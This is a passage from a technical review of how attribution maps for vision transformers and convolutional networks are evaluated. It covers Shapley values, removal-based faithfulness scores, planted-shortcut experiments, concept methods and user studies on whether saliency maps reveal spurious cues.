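The values still depend on the kind of removal. With zeroed value vectors in the one-layer model, the face adds 0.30, the hair 1.20 and the background 0, regardless of order. With dropped tokens, the face adds 0.5 if it appears first but lowers the logit from 4 to 1.67 if only the hair is already present. If an empty image has a logit of 0, the averages over the six orders are −0.65 for the face, 2.38 for the hair and −0.23 for the background. Both sets of values add up to 1.5, so we cannot use the sum to tell which set answers the user's question.

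An image with 196 patches has 2^196 possible subsets, so exact values are out of reach. Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP, a standard way to estimate them by sampling, needed more than 100,000 runs of the model per image. Their method, ViT-Shapley, trains a second transformer to output the scores of all patches in one pass. During training it receives an image, a random subset s decides which patches count as visible, and the loss is

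(v(s) − v(nothing) − Σ_(i in s) φ_i)²

The scores of the visible patches should therefore add up to the change they cause. With suitable probabilities for the subsets, the exact Shapley values minimise this loss, so training never requires them as targets. Covert and colleagues also proved that the average error shrinks to zero as the loss approaches its minimum. But a user can't determine the error from the loss, because computing the minimum would require the exact values. In Covert and colleagues' tests, one pass was about as accurate as 120,000 model runs with KernelSHAP.

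Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, report that ViT-Shapley takes about 19 hours to train for a dataset with ten classes. They left it out of their localisation tests on ImageNet because it could not scale to 1,000 classes. A sex predictor has only two classes, so only the training time would be a problem.

Because v(s) comes from the fine-tuned model, it can reflect correlations that the original model ignores. At best, the fine-tuned model outputs the average of the original model's predictions over all images that share the visible patches. Suppose that half of all photographs show long hair, and that one studio's backdrop appears in every photograph with long hair and in no other. The original model outputs 0.8 for photographs with long hair and 0.2 for the rest, without using the backdrop. With nothing visible, the fine-tuned model should output 0.5. With only the backdrop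 visible, it should output 0.8, because everyone photographed there had long hair. Hair and backdrop then get 0.15 each, although the original model does not rely on the backdrop. This problem matters most for shortcuts, because they often occur together with other cues in the training data.

Removing patches reveals almost nothing about diffuse cues. If exposure adds 2 to every value vector of the one-layer model, the logit rises to 3.5. Dropping the hair token still lowers it by 1.07, as before, because the remaining patches supply the full 2.0. Occlusion with dropped tokens therefore gives the same map whether or not the model relies on exposure. Shapley values include the 2.0 but divide it equally among the patches. With 196 patches, this would add about 0.01 to each, too little to notice in a heatmap.

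### Grading a map by removal

Researchers can test a map's ranking of patches with deletion and insertion scores, like those for the filtered attention maps. Deletion removes the highest-ranked patches first, so a good ranking gives a low score. Insertion adds them first to an empty or blurred image, so a good ranking gives a high score. Each score is the area under the class probability curve, which is roughly the average probability over all steps.

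Su and Luo build a faithfulness score from two deletion curves, one that removes the least important patches first and one that removes the most important first:

faithfulness = area (least important first) − area (most important first)

The one-layer model shows how this separates a good ranking from a poor one. If we zero the value vectors in the order hair, face, background, the probability of "female" goes from 0.82 to 0.57, 0.50 and 0.50, an average of 0.60. The same calculation for the other orders gives:

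| Ranking | Least important first | Most important first | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution (hair, face, background) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| By attention weight (face, hair, background) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

On a Base model and ImageNet photographs, Su and Luo report scores of 0.27 for attention rollout and 0.38 for their own method, which keeps evidence against a class. They dismiss ViT-Shapley, noting that it reached only 0.294 on ten classes. That figure is the difference between the insertion score (0.985) and deletion score (0.691) published by Covert and colleagues. But Covert's classifier had been trained to handle missing patches and still averaged 0.951 when patches were removed in random order. This leaves less room for a difference between the insertion and deletion curves, so the 0.294 is not comparable with Su and Luo's 0.38.

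ViT-Shapley clearly outperformed the other methods in the original tests. On bone X-rays its deletion score was 0.31 (lower is better), compared with 0.54 for the plain gradient, 0.59 for last-layer attention, 0.69 for rollout and 0.85 for a random order. The test was biased towards ViT-Shapley, which had been trained to predict how removing patches changes the output of the same classifier used for scoring, but it also led when the team used a separately trained classifier. When they retrained classifiers on the masked photographs, several other methods had better deletion results. The team suspected that these classifiers could identify the object from the shape of the deleted area. Without position embeddings, ViT-Shapley led again when few patches were deleted.

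### The choice of replacement

Like integrated gradients, any test that removes pixels needs a baseline, in this case something to replace the pixels with. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a convolutional network. They replaced the removed pixels with single colours, noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and filtered versions of the image, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They report the same instability for a vision transformer.

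Even for a linear model with the score Σ w_i x_i, the explanation method that the test favours depends on how the test alters pixels. Replacing pixel i with zero removes w_i x_i from the score, which favours methods that compute this product, such as input times gradient. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by w_i / 2 on average, so the ranking depends only on the slope w_i, which favours the plain gradient. Suppose one pixel has slope 1 and brightness 0.9, and another has slope 2 and brightness 0.1. The zero baseline ranks the first pixel higher (0.9 against 0.2), while noise ranks the second higher (1.0 against 0.5).

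Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 baselines. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading, because 80% of the insertion score comes from images far outside the range the network was trained on. A ranking that depends on how a network responds to such images may have little to do with the original photograph. None of the standard baselines both removed the information and kept the image realistic. The team's own baseline, an image optimised to bring the network's last internal features to zero, balanced these two aims better but has to be computed for each model.

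### Removing one group at a time

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) object to removing patches cumulatively. In their example on a Base model, removing 30% of the pixels lowered confidence by more than 0.9, even when the order was random, so the later steps could not show whether the remaining pixels mattered. Random maps did better than some established methods on several standard removal scores.

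Their score, SaCo, sorts the pixels by importance and divides them into equal groups, usually ten. It replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour and records the drop in probability. For each pair of groups, the difference between their total scores s counts as positive if the group with the higher score caused at least as large a drop, and as negative otherwise:

SaCo = Σ ±(s_i − s_j) / Σ |s_i − s_j|

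SaCo lies between −1 and 1, and a random map should score about zero. For the attention map of the one-layer model, we can treat each patch as a group, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zeroing the hair has a larger effect than zeroing the face, although the face has the higher score, so that pair counts as −0.3. The other two pairs count as +0.5 and +0.2, which gives a SaCo of 0.4. If we drop tokens instead, removing the face raises the probability, so the face counts as the smallest drop and SaCo for the same map is −0.6. SaCo therefore solves the problem of cumulative removal, but it still depends on how we remove patches.

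Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on three vision transformers. The table shows six of them on ImageNet, with different numbers of groups:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer) | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| ATTCAT, another transformer method | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
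| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Adding gradients to last-layer attention raised the score from 0.18 to 0.38, whereas combining all layers without gradients raised it only to 0.25. The ranking also depends on the number of groups. ATTCAT scores below rollout with five groups but nearly matches the best method with 20. SaCo shares a weakness with occlusion. If two groups contain the same evidence, removing either one changes the prediction little, so a map that correctly highlights both can score poorly.

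### The same output from different features

Removal scores depend only on the model's output, and a model can reach the same output in more than one way. Suppose a gender classifier relies on hair for the full photograph but can also use lipstick. If a map ranks the lips highest, an insertion test adds them first and the classifier immediately outputs "female". The map then gets an excellent score even though the prediction for the full photograph relied on hair.

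In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched directly for the pixel order with the best insertion score. The resulting maps were fragmented and noisy, yet they beat every standard method. The researchers then identified the internal channels that supported the prediction for the complete image, switched them off and repeated the insertion test. On two convolutional networks, the optimised maps kept 79% and 82% of their score, while the maps from standard methods with high insertion scores kept 36 to 46%. The optimised order had made the networks reach the same answer largely through features other than those they used for the complete image.

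For transformers, the evidence is less direct. On DeiT-Small, the optimised maps had an insertion score of 0.84, while existing methods reached at most 0.60. The optimiser could also produce the requested class from an all-black picture for 99.5% of targets, so a high score doesn't require evidence from a photograph. But when Zhang and McMillan masked the patch tokens that supported the original prediction, the optimised maps kept 45% of their score and AttnLRP maps kept 47%, so this test did not distinguish them. The optimised maps did move the last attention layer's activations further from their original values than the AttnLRP maps did.

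Preventing changes that moved internal activations away from their original values reduced the black-picture successes to 0.1% and the insertion score to 0.61, still slightly above the existing methods. The largest gains in insertion score therefore came from patterns that carry little information about the original prediction. Ordinary maps are not optimised for the score in this way, but a small lead in insertion score is only weak evidence that one map describes the prediction better than another.

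### Scores that reward covering the object

Localisation scores compare the attribution map with a human-drawn outline, without removing any patches. The pointing game, for example, checks whether the map's highest value lies inside the object's bounding box.

Scores that compare a map with human outlines penalise it for correctly highlighting a background shortcut, such as a studio backdrop. Experts can at least outline the evidence that a model should use to detect a tumour, but nobody knows what to outline for a model that predicts sex from retinal images.

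The pointing game can also be too easy. Nishankar and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the box around the object covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point scored 0.61. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on a Swin transformer. When they replaced the box with the object's silhouette, the same Grad-CAM maps placed only 51% of their brightness inside it, compared with 18% for a random map.

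### Do the rankings carry over?

This benchmark, published in August 2026, compared 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven transformer or hybrid models. It ranked the methods by the pointing game on each model. The rankings from different models had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM's pointing-game score was 0.98 on ResNet-50 and 0.93 on a standard Base vision transformer, but 0.55 on the larger of two EfficientViT models, which use a simplified form of attention. Grad-CAM++, a variant with different weights, fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on the Base model. A method's results on convolutional networks therefore don't reliably predict how it will behave on a transformer.

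The team also changed random sets of pixels and correlated the change in output with the total attribution of those pixels, a measure called faithfulness correlation. The averages for all methods and models lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while scores for single images varied by about 0.23 around them. The differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

Two design choices may partly explain this result. Each run changed only 224 of 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, which may be too few to affect the output much. The team also took the absolute value of every attribution score first, so strong evidence against a class looked like strong evidence for it. In the one-layer model, this would change the score for short hair from −1.20 to +1.20. The result is a reason for caution about this standard procedure, but it does not show that all the methods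 are equally faithful.

*Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) had earlier found a difference with the same kind of score on chest X-rays. It compared three methods on a Base model that distinguished Covid-19, other lung infections and healthy lungs. Over 300 images, a relevance method by Chefer and colleagues averaged 0.16 (standard deviation 0.18), attention rollout 0.10 (0.08) and LIME 0.07 (0.13). The averages are fairly precise with so many images, but the spread makes the score of any single map unreliable.

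Rollout's average correlation of 0.10 may be only noise. Because rollout gives the same map for every class, Komorowski and colleagues took the absolute value of its correlations before averaging them, and absolute values have a positive average even for pure noise. Normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.125 would produce absolute values with the reported average of 0.10 and standard deviation of 0.08.

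### Two medical comparisons that disagree

In 2025, two studies of medical images came to apparently opposite conclusions about Grad-CAM. Chung and colleagues found that attention maps generally surpassed it, while *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* reported that Grad-CAM consistently outperformed an attention method. Their designs differed in almost every respect:

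| | Attention above Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM above attention |
|---|---|---|
| Attention method | Class token's attention in the last layer | Rollout weighted by gradients |
| Models | Base vision transformer, four ways of setting its starting weights | Standard ViT, DeiT, DINO and Swin |
| Images | Polyps, breast tumours, oesophagus, bones | Blood cells, breast ultrasound |
| Score | Overlap with boxes drawn by medical experts | Insertion and deletion |

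The first study had 50 annotated images per dataset. On bone X-rays with supervised pretraining, the brightest point of the attention map was inside the expert's box in 94% of cases, compared with 56% for Grad-CAM. Chefer's method also reached 94% and overlapped better with the boxes. The boxes show where the disease is, so these figures do not establish that the model relied on it. Chung and colleagues themselves warn that spurious correlations can make such evaluations misleading.

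The second study graded maps by the model's output, which is closer to measuring reliance, but its results do not justify the word "consistently". Across four models, two datasets and two scores, Grad-CAM did better in ten comparisons and rollout in five, with one tie. On the standard supervised vision transformer, the type most similar to a model in the first study, rollout had the better deletion score on both blood cells (0.42 against 0.60) and ultrasound (0.61 against 0.63). Grad-CAM's advantage came mainly from DeiT and DINO, and from the insertion score on ultrasound.

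Much of the contradiction therefore disappears once the models are matched. The rest could come from differences in the attention methods, the images or the scores. Both kinds of result could even be correct for the same model. For example, if a diagnostic model uses a patient's age as a shortcut, its attention map could cover the lesion while its output depends mostly on signs of age elsewhere in the image. Neither study computed both kinds of score for the same maps, which would show whether the scores diverge in this way.

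## Do explanations expose a shortcut that was planted on purpose?

Removal scores and expert-drawn boxes can't establish which attribution map is right, partly because nobody knows for certain what the model relies on. Researchers can know this if they plant the shortcut themselves. They add a cue to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then check whether an explanation reveals it. They also need a clean model that doesn't rely on the cue, because an explanation that points to the cue in both models doesn't show which one relies on it.

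### Planting a cue and confirming reliance

Adding a cue to the training images doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore measured reliance with a spurious score, the share of test images that switched to the cue's class when the cue was added. They used only images that lacked the cue and that the model did not already assign to that class. A shortcut model had to score above 0.85, and a clean model had to score below 0.1 for every class and every cue in the study.

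The one-layer model with face, hair and background patches shows why the clean model matters. Suppose that a photographer's logo appears in the background of every training photograph labelled "female". In both models the logo draws 40% of the attention, but its value vector is (6, 0) in the shortcut model and (0, 0) in the clean one. For a person with short hair and no logo in the picture, both models output a logit of −0.90, which means "male". Adding the logo gives:

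| | Face | Hair | Logo | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, both models | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Contribution, shortcut model | 0.20 | −0.80 | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| Contribution, clean model | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.60 |

Adding the logo switches the prediction to "female" only in the shortcut model. An attention map highlights the logo equally in both models, so it wrongly suggests that the clean model relies on it too. A map of the contributions distinguishes the models, but only when the logo is in the picture. Without the logo, the models do exactly the same computation, so their maps are identical.

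The logo also raises the clean model's logit slightly, from −0.90 to −0.60, because it takes attention away from the hair. A cue with a low spurious score therefore rarely switches a prediction, but it can still change the logit.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

The same group had earlier used the whole background as the planted shortcut. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to distinguish birds from dogs. The network classified pictures of sky or bamboo alone with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

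The team computed maps with 15 methods for 190 images and compared them with two targets. One target was a mask that gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. The other weighted this mask by the method's own map of the same background with the animal removed. The team measured similarity with SSIM, a score of how alike two pictures look, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated noise. Six of the methods scored as follows:

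| Method | Background mask | Mask weighted by the method's own map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad (variance instead of SmoothGrad's average) | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can identify a planted background. The second column supports this only weakly, because its target comes from the method being tested. VarGrad scores best there but almost worst against the plain mask. A high score in the second column mainly shows that the map stays the same when the animal is removed, and two nearly black maps would also score well. The first column is more independent, and 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it. But it compares the maps with masks, not with a clean model's maps. The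 background fills much of the picture, so a clean model's map might also have resembled the mask to some degree.

The same methods failed to expose a different planted defect. The team mislabeled 10% of the training images and compared each image's map with the map from a network that had learned the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of the error.

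### Misses: tags, stripes and blur

The 2022 study added clean models and medical images. Its networks, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognised ten breeds of dog. The hand model is close to a demographic predictor, since the stages run from infancy to the end of puberty. The team planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background), each in one class only. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty.

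When an image contained the cue, a perfect map of the shortcut model would have highlighted only the cue. The team scored how similar the actual maps were to this ideal, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the tag on hand X-rays, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored 0.65 to 0.67, and guided backpropagation scored 0.81. For the blur, the four methods scored only 0.13 to 0.21. Blur scores were also low on knees (0.13 to 0.31) and dogs (0.29 to 0.35).

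A second table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same measure of blur on hand X-rays, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The low figures agree with the paper's conclusions and with other work. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets so that they knew which features a model had to rely on. They found deficiencies in saliency maps, attention weights and models that select part of the input as their rationale. According to the 2022 study, Zhou and colleagues also found attribution ineffective for cues that people can't readily see.

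Blur resembles the suspected cues for race in X-rays more than a tag does. Blur is a lack of fine detail, and a blurred area has few edges for an attribution map to highlight. But the planted blur was an easier case than exposure because it was confined to the background, so a mask could mark the correct region.

### False alarms on clean models

A user who sees a highlighted tag will want to know whether a clean model's map would have looked different. The 2022 study compared the maps of both kinds of model with the same ideal, a mask of the tag alone. In each pair below, the first score is for the shortcut model and the second for the clean one:

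| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The gap is at most 0.21. On dogs, the plain gradient of the *clean* model resembles the tag mask more closely than that of the shortcut model. Guided backpropagation scores highest for shortcut models, but also for clean models on hands, knees and dogs. This makes sense because its maps look like the output of an edge detector whatever the network's weights are, and a tag has sharp edges.

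The clean models' scores probably overstate the problem. Most of the mask is empty, so any mostly dark map will resemble it. A clean model may also respond slightly to the tag without changing its prediction, as in the logo example, and a map that shows this is not wrong. Neither point helps a user who has only one model and one map, because the tag would look suspicious either way.

Yang (2019) had already found in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that some methods are more likely than others to credit a feature the model hardly relies on. The benchmark compares attribution maps across pairs of models and pairs of images, where the researchers know which member of each pair makes a feature more important. A method fails if it gives the feature equal importance in both, so the researchers don't need to know the exact score it should have given.

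### When nobody suspects the cue

The experiments with tags assume that somebody knows where to look. To simulate a user who does not, the 2022 study used images without the cue and compared the shortcut model's maps with the clean model's. If the maps look alike, the user cannot tell from them that the model learned a shortcut. When the planted shortcut was a tag, the similarity on hand X-rays was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation.

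Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods cannot reveal an unknown shortcut. By their own scale, however, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so the maps of the two models differed considerably. This difference isn't enough to indicate a shortcut, because two clean networks trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much. Comparing such pairs would provide the missing baseline, but in practice the user has no clean model to compare with.

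The simulation also assumes that the user never sees the cue. A tag common enough to become a shortcut would probably appear in many held-out images from the same hospital, and someone browsing the maps might notice it. The assumption is more realistic when a model is deployed at a hospital that doesn't use the tag and starts making mistakes there.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) planted a shortcut by putting a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep and leaving the images of cows unchanged. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these images. On test images without squares, the network often classified sheep as cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in a misclassified image. The map does not reveal the cause, because the image has no red square to highlight.

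The empty corner affects the prediction, since pasting a red square there should change it. Integrated gradients could in principle show this if the baseline were the same photograph with the square added. But only someone who already suspected that the square was a shortcut would choose that baseline.

### Tracing a prediction to the training images

The red square is missing from the test image but present in the training data. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test image would change if a training image were given more weight, and rank the training images by that estimate. In the 2022 study, shortcut models had more images with the planted cue at the top of this ranking, but only when the test image also had the cue. Such rankings are commonly checked by measuring the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. This share was higher for shortcut models,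 which would falsely reassure a user who didn't know about the cue.

Bacha and George start from the test image without the cue and add a map of the training image. For each of the two images they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The similarity of the images is the cosine of the angle between these gradients, and the map is the slope of the similarity with respect to the training image's pixels:

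S = cos(g_test, g_train)

map = ∂S / ∂x_train

If S is positive, a small training step on the training image should also reduce the loss on the test image. The map shows which pixels of the training image affect S most. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square. This alone is not very informative, since the training images of sheep already had the square. The map is more informative because it highlighted the square rather than the animal.

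A repeat of the experiment used a small convolutional network and placed a coloured square on a varying proportion of the training images of dogs. As the proportion rose, the network classified more ships with a square as dogs, and a larger share of the maps' strongest pixels fell inside the square. The measurement used only five test images for each proportion. It also lacks a test for false alarms, because without squares in the training images there is nothing to highlight by mistake. A better control would be a network trained on images in which the square is equally common in every class.

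The method requires access to the training data, and somebody still has to recognise what the map shows, which is easy for a red square and much harder for blur. Bacha and George also computed such maps for a Base vision transformer and found a blocky structure that followed the patches, but they did not test the transformer with a planted square.

### Searching outside the object in vision transformers

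Another way to find an unknown shortcut is to check whether the influential parts of the image lie outside the object. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, do this by dropping one patch token at a time and recording the absolute change in the probability of the correct class. They then compare the tokens outside the object's bounding box with those inside:

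average index = mean change outside / mean change inside

maximum index = largest change outside / largest change inside

A value above 1 means that the patches outside the box have more influence than those inside it. For ImageNet photographs that all three Base models classified correctly, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for the supervised model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for a model trained to reconstruct hidden patches. Some photographs had a high index because the influential tokens covered a watermark, which is the kind of cue the method should find.

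Other classes had a high index for less worrying reasons. The classes with the highest maximum index in the supervised model were "space bar" (4.99), "puck" (3.84) and "ping-pong ball" (3.35), all tiny objects in large scenes. A keyboard is a reliable sign of a space bar in almost any photograph, so relying on it is not a shortcut. Kang and colleagues also list boxes that cover the wrong area as a cause of high values. Because they used natural photographs without a planted cue, nobody knows which high values were false alarms or how many shortcuts the method missed.

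Their comparison with Grad-CAM doesn't settle this either. Masking the 20 patches ranked highest by token dropping lowered the supervised model's confidence by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM's top 20. But a test that removes patches favours token dropping, as it favoured ViT-Shapley.

The method needs 196 extra runs of the model per image, so the team tried to replace it with last-layer attention. The attention-based index correlated strongly with the original for DINO, moderately for the reconstruction model and weakly for the supervised model. The team also fine-tuned vision transformers to classify masses in mammograms and showed cases where patches outside the breast had the most influence.

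The index would be hard to apply to a demographic predictor. In a portrait, for example, its value would depend on whether the box includes the hair. The index would also fail to detect a cue spread across many patches, as does any method that removes patches one at a time.

### Naming the cue with concepts and words

Unlike heatmaps, concept methods require the user to name a possible cue and supply examples of it. The 2022 study tested one such method, TCAV, which trains a linear classifier on a layer's activations to separate images with the cue, such as a hospital tag, from images without it. The classifier's weights give a direction in the activations, and TCAV measures whether a class's score rises along that direction.

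When the team tested the tag and the stripes as concepts, TCAV distinguished shortcut models from clean ones and raised fewer false alarms on clean models than the heatmaps did. It struggled to detect the blur even when blur was the concept tested. When the team tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for shortcut and clean models did not differ significantly for any planted cue, so a user who tests only these concepts gets no warning about the tag. Automatic segmentation can propose concepts instead of the user, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images the team tried.

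In a model that links images and text, an image classifier is a vector in the same space as word vectors, so researchers can approximate it by a weighted sum of words and read off the weights. Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, tested this on medical image classification by planting demographic and other biases in the training data. The planted attribute was a shortcut the classifier could use rather than the label it was trained to predict. The method detected biases the team had encoded explicitly but failed with implicit ones, particularly biological sex.

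Bertolini and colleagues suspect that the features that describe sex in images aren't aligned with those that describe it in text. This would hide a shortcut. Suppose a classifier for fluid in the lungs is the vector (3, 4, 0), where the first coordinate stands for fluid, the second for sex as it appears in X-rays and the third for sex as it appears in text. The word "fluid" is (1, 0, 0) and the word "female" is (0, 0, 1). The best approximation of the classifier using these words is 3 × "fluid" + 0 × "female", although the classifier gives sex a larger weight than fluid. The part left over, (0, 4, 0), makes up 16/25 or 64% of the classifier's squared length. A poor fit can thus indicate that the list of words is missing something, but it doesn't identify what.

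### What people make of the maps

An explanation that does well on numerical measures may still fail to change anyone's mind. In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With maps from the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's maps did not highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended it. Participants firmly rejected models with other defects, mainly because those models predicted the wrong breeds.

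The 2022 study asked 200 people to do a similar task and told only some of them about the possible cues. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who didn't know about the cue. Judging by the medians, SmoothGrad did slightly better than that, because people who saw its explanations without knowing about the cue rated the shortcut model 3, one point lower than the clean one. But a 3 means doubt, not rejection, and people who knew about the cue rated the shortcut model no lower with SmoothGrad. Only people who knew about the cue and saw the TCAV results rejected the shortcut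 model.

Participants in both studies could judge dog breeds and had some idea of where a map should point. People don't have such expectations for a model that predicts sex from retinal images, so nobody can notice when a map highlights the wrong place. The maps would have to be informative without that help.

In hospitals, people often take a map that highlights the right organ as reassurance. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether that is justified. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a Base vision transformer to detect diseases in X-rays from one American centre, and checked 303,768 decisions per model on images from that centre, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They planted no cue, and both were task models. Between 47% and 66% of the diseases the models reported were false positives, so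 a warning sign would have been useful.

The team measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. If the chest covers 60% of the image and receives 90% of the map's total, its enrichment is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The AUCs for separating correct from false reports were:

| Score | DenseNet-121, home | DenseNet-121, Hanoi | Transformer, home | Transformer, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the Grad-CAM map | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

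On data from the networks' training source, model confidence detected errors with an AUC of 0.65 for the DenseNet and 0.66 for the transformer. Randomising the weights changed the maps, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned, but they carried almost no information about errors. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector never improved its AUC by more than 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011.

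For the DenseNet in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the detector's AUC by 0.023. At the original centre, concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors after adjusting for confidence, but in Hanoi they were associated with fewer. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to a different mix of diseases. Grad-CAM worked poorly on the transformer, and LIME and SHAP did no better, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54. The team did not test methods designed for transformers.

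A false positive can come from strong evidence inside the chest, so a map can look sensible even when the diagnosis is wrong. The study had no human readers, so it can't show how radiologists would respond to the maps. But it cites a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations failed to offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

### Maps as a test of a stated suspicion

Defenders of attribution maps can reply that a map should test for a suspected cue, not discover an unknown one. For visible cues, the 2022 study similarly advises users to choose images that contain the suspected cue and compute the map for the class that the cue would support. The study's examples of success include LIME maps that showed an Inception-v3 network relying on snow to recognise wolves.

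The results with planted tags and stripes support part of this reply, because the maps of shortcut models did highlight them. A map that doesn't highlight a suspected tag is some evidence, though not proof, that the model doesn't rely on it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even a score of zero from integrated gradients doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. A highlighted tag is weaker evidence of reliance, since the maps of clean models often highlight it too. Suppose that maps highlight the tag in 90% of shortcut models and 60% of clean ones, and that both kinds are equally likely beforehand. A highlighted tag then raises the probability of reliance only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, while a tag that isn't highlighted lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

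Somebody who suspects a tag can also paste it into images that lack it and count how many predictions switch. The researchers used this test to identify their shortcut models, and it requires no map. There is therefore more reason to use maps when the cue is hard to edit, like hair in a photograph. The user could train a second gender classifier on photographs in which hair length is unrelated to the label, then compare the two models' maps of the same faces. If only the original model's maps highlight the hair, the contrast between hair and background can't fully explain the highlighting. The results with blur suggest that even this comparison could miss the cue if it is exposure or fine texture.

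## Do maps combined over many images reveal what single maps miss?

When a gender classifier relies on lipstick, its map for a single photograph often doesn't highlight the mouth. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) shows six Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional classifier that used lipstick as a shortcut. The mouth stands out in only some of them, so a user who checked just one or two photographs could miss the shortcut.

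Averaging maps over many images helps if their errors are random. Averaging n maps then reduces the typical error to 1/√n of a single map's, so averaging 100 maps reduces it to a tenth. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the maps share. Guided backpropagation traces edges almost regardless of a network's weights, so averaging its maps of a thousand aligned faces would produce a clear outline of a face but reveal little about the model.

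### Moving every map onto one face

Averaging also requires that a given pixel show the same part of the face in every photograph. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, 2021) does this by fitting a three-dimensional face model to the photograph and to a standard frontal face, which links each point on one to a point on the other. The method occludes a square at each point in the photograph and plots the drop in confidence on the standard face. It then divides each pixel's total by the number of squares that covered it, because the points are unevenly spaced. Without this step the nose, where points are sparse, did not stand out. Averaging the results over all test photographs gives the map for the whole model.

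They chose occlusion after comparing it with gradient methods and Grad-CAM on VGG-Face, a convolutional network that recognises people. Grad-CAM and its variants mostly highlighted the centre of the face, which is of little use when every photograph is centred on a face.

The average map was recognisable after 100 photographs and practically unchanged after 1,000. John and colleagues take this as a sign that face networks consistently rely on a few features, but an average also converges for inconsistent models. If a classifier relied on the lips in half the photographs and the eyebrows in the other half, the average would converge on a map showing both at half strength, which would be accurate for none of the photographs.

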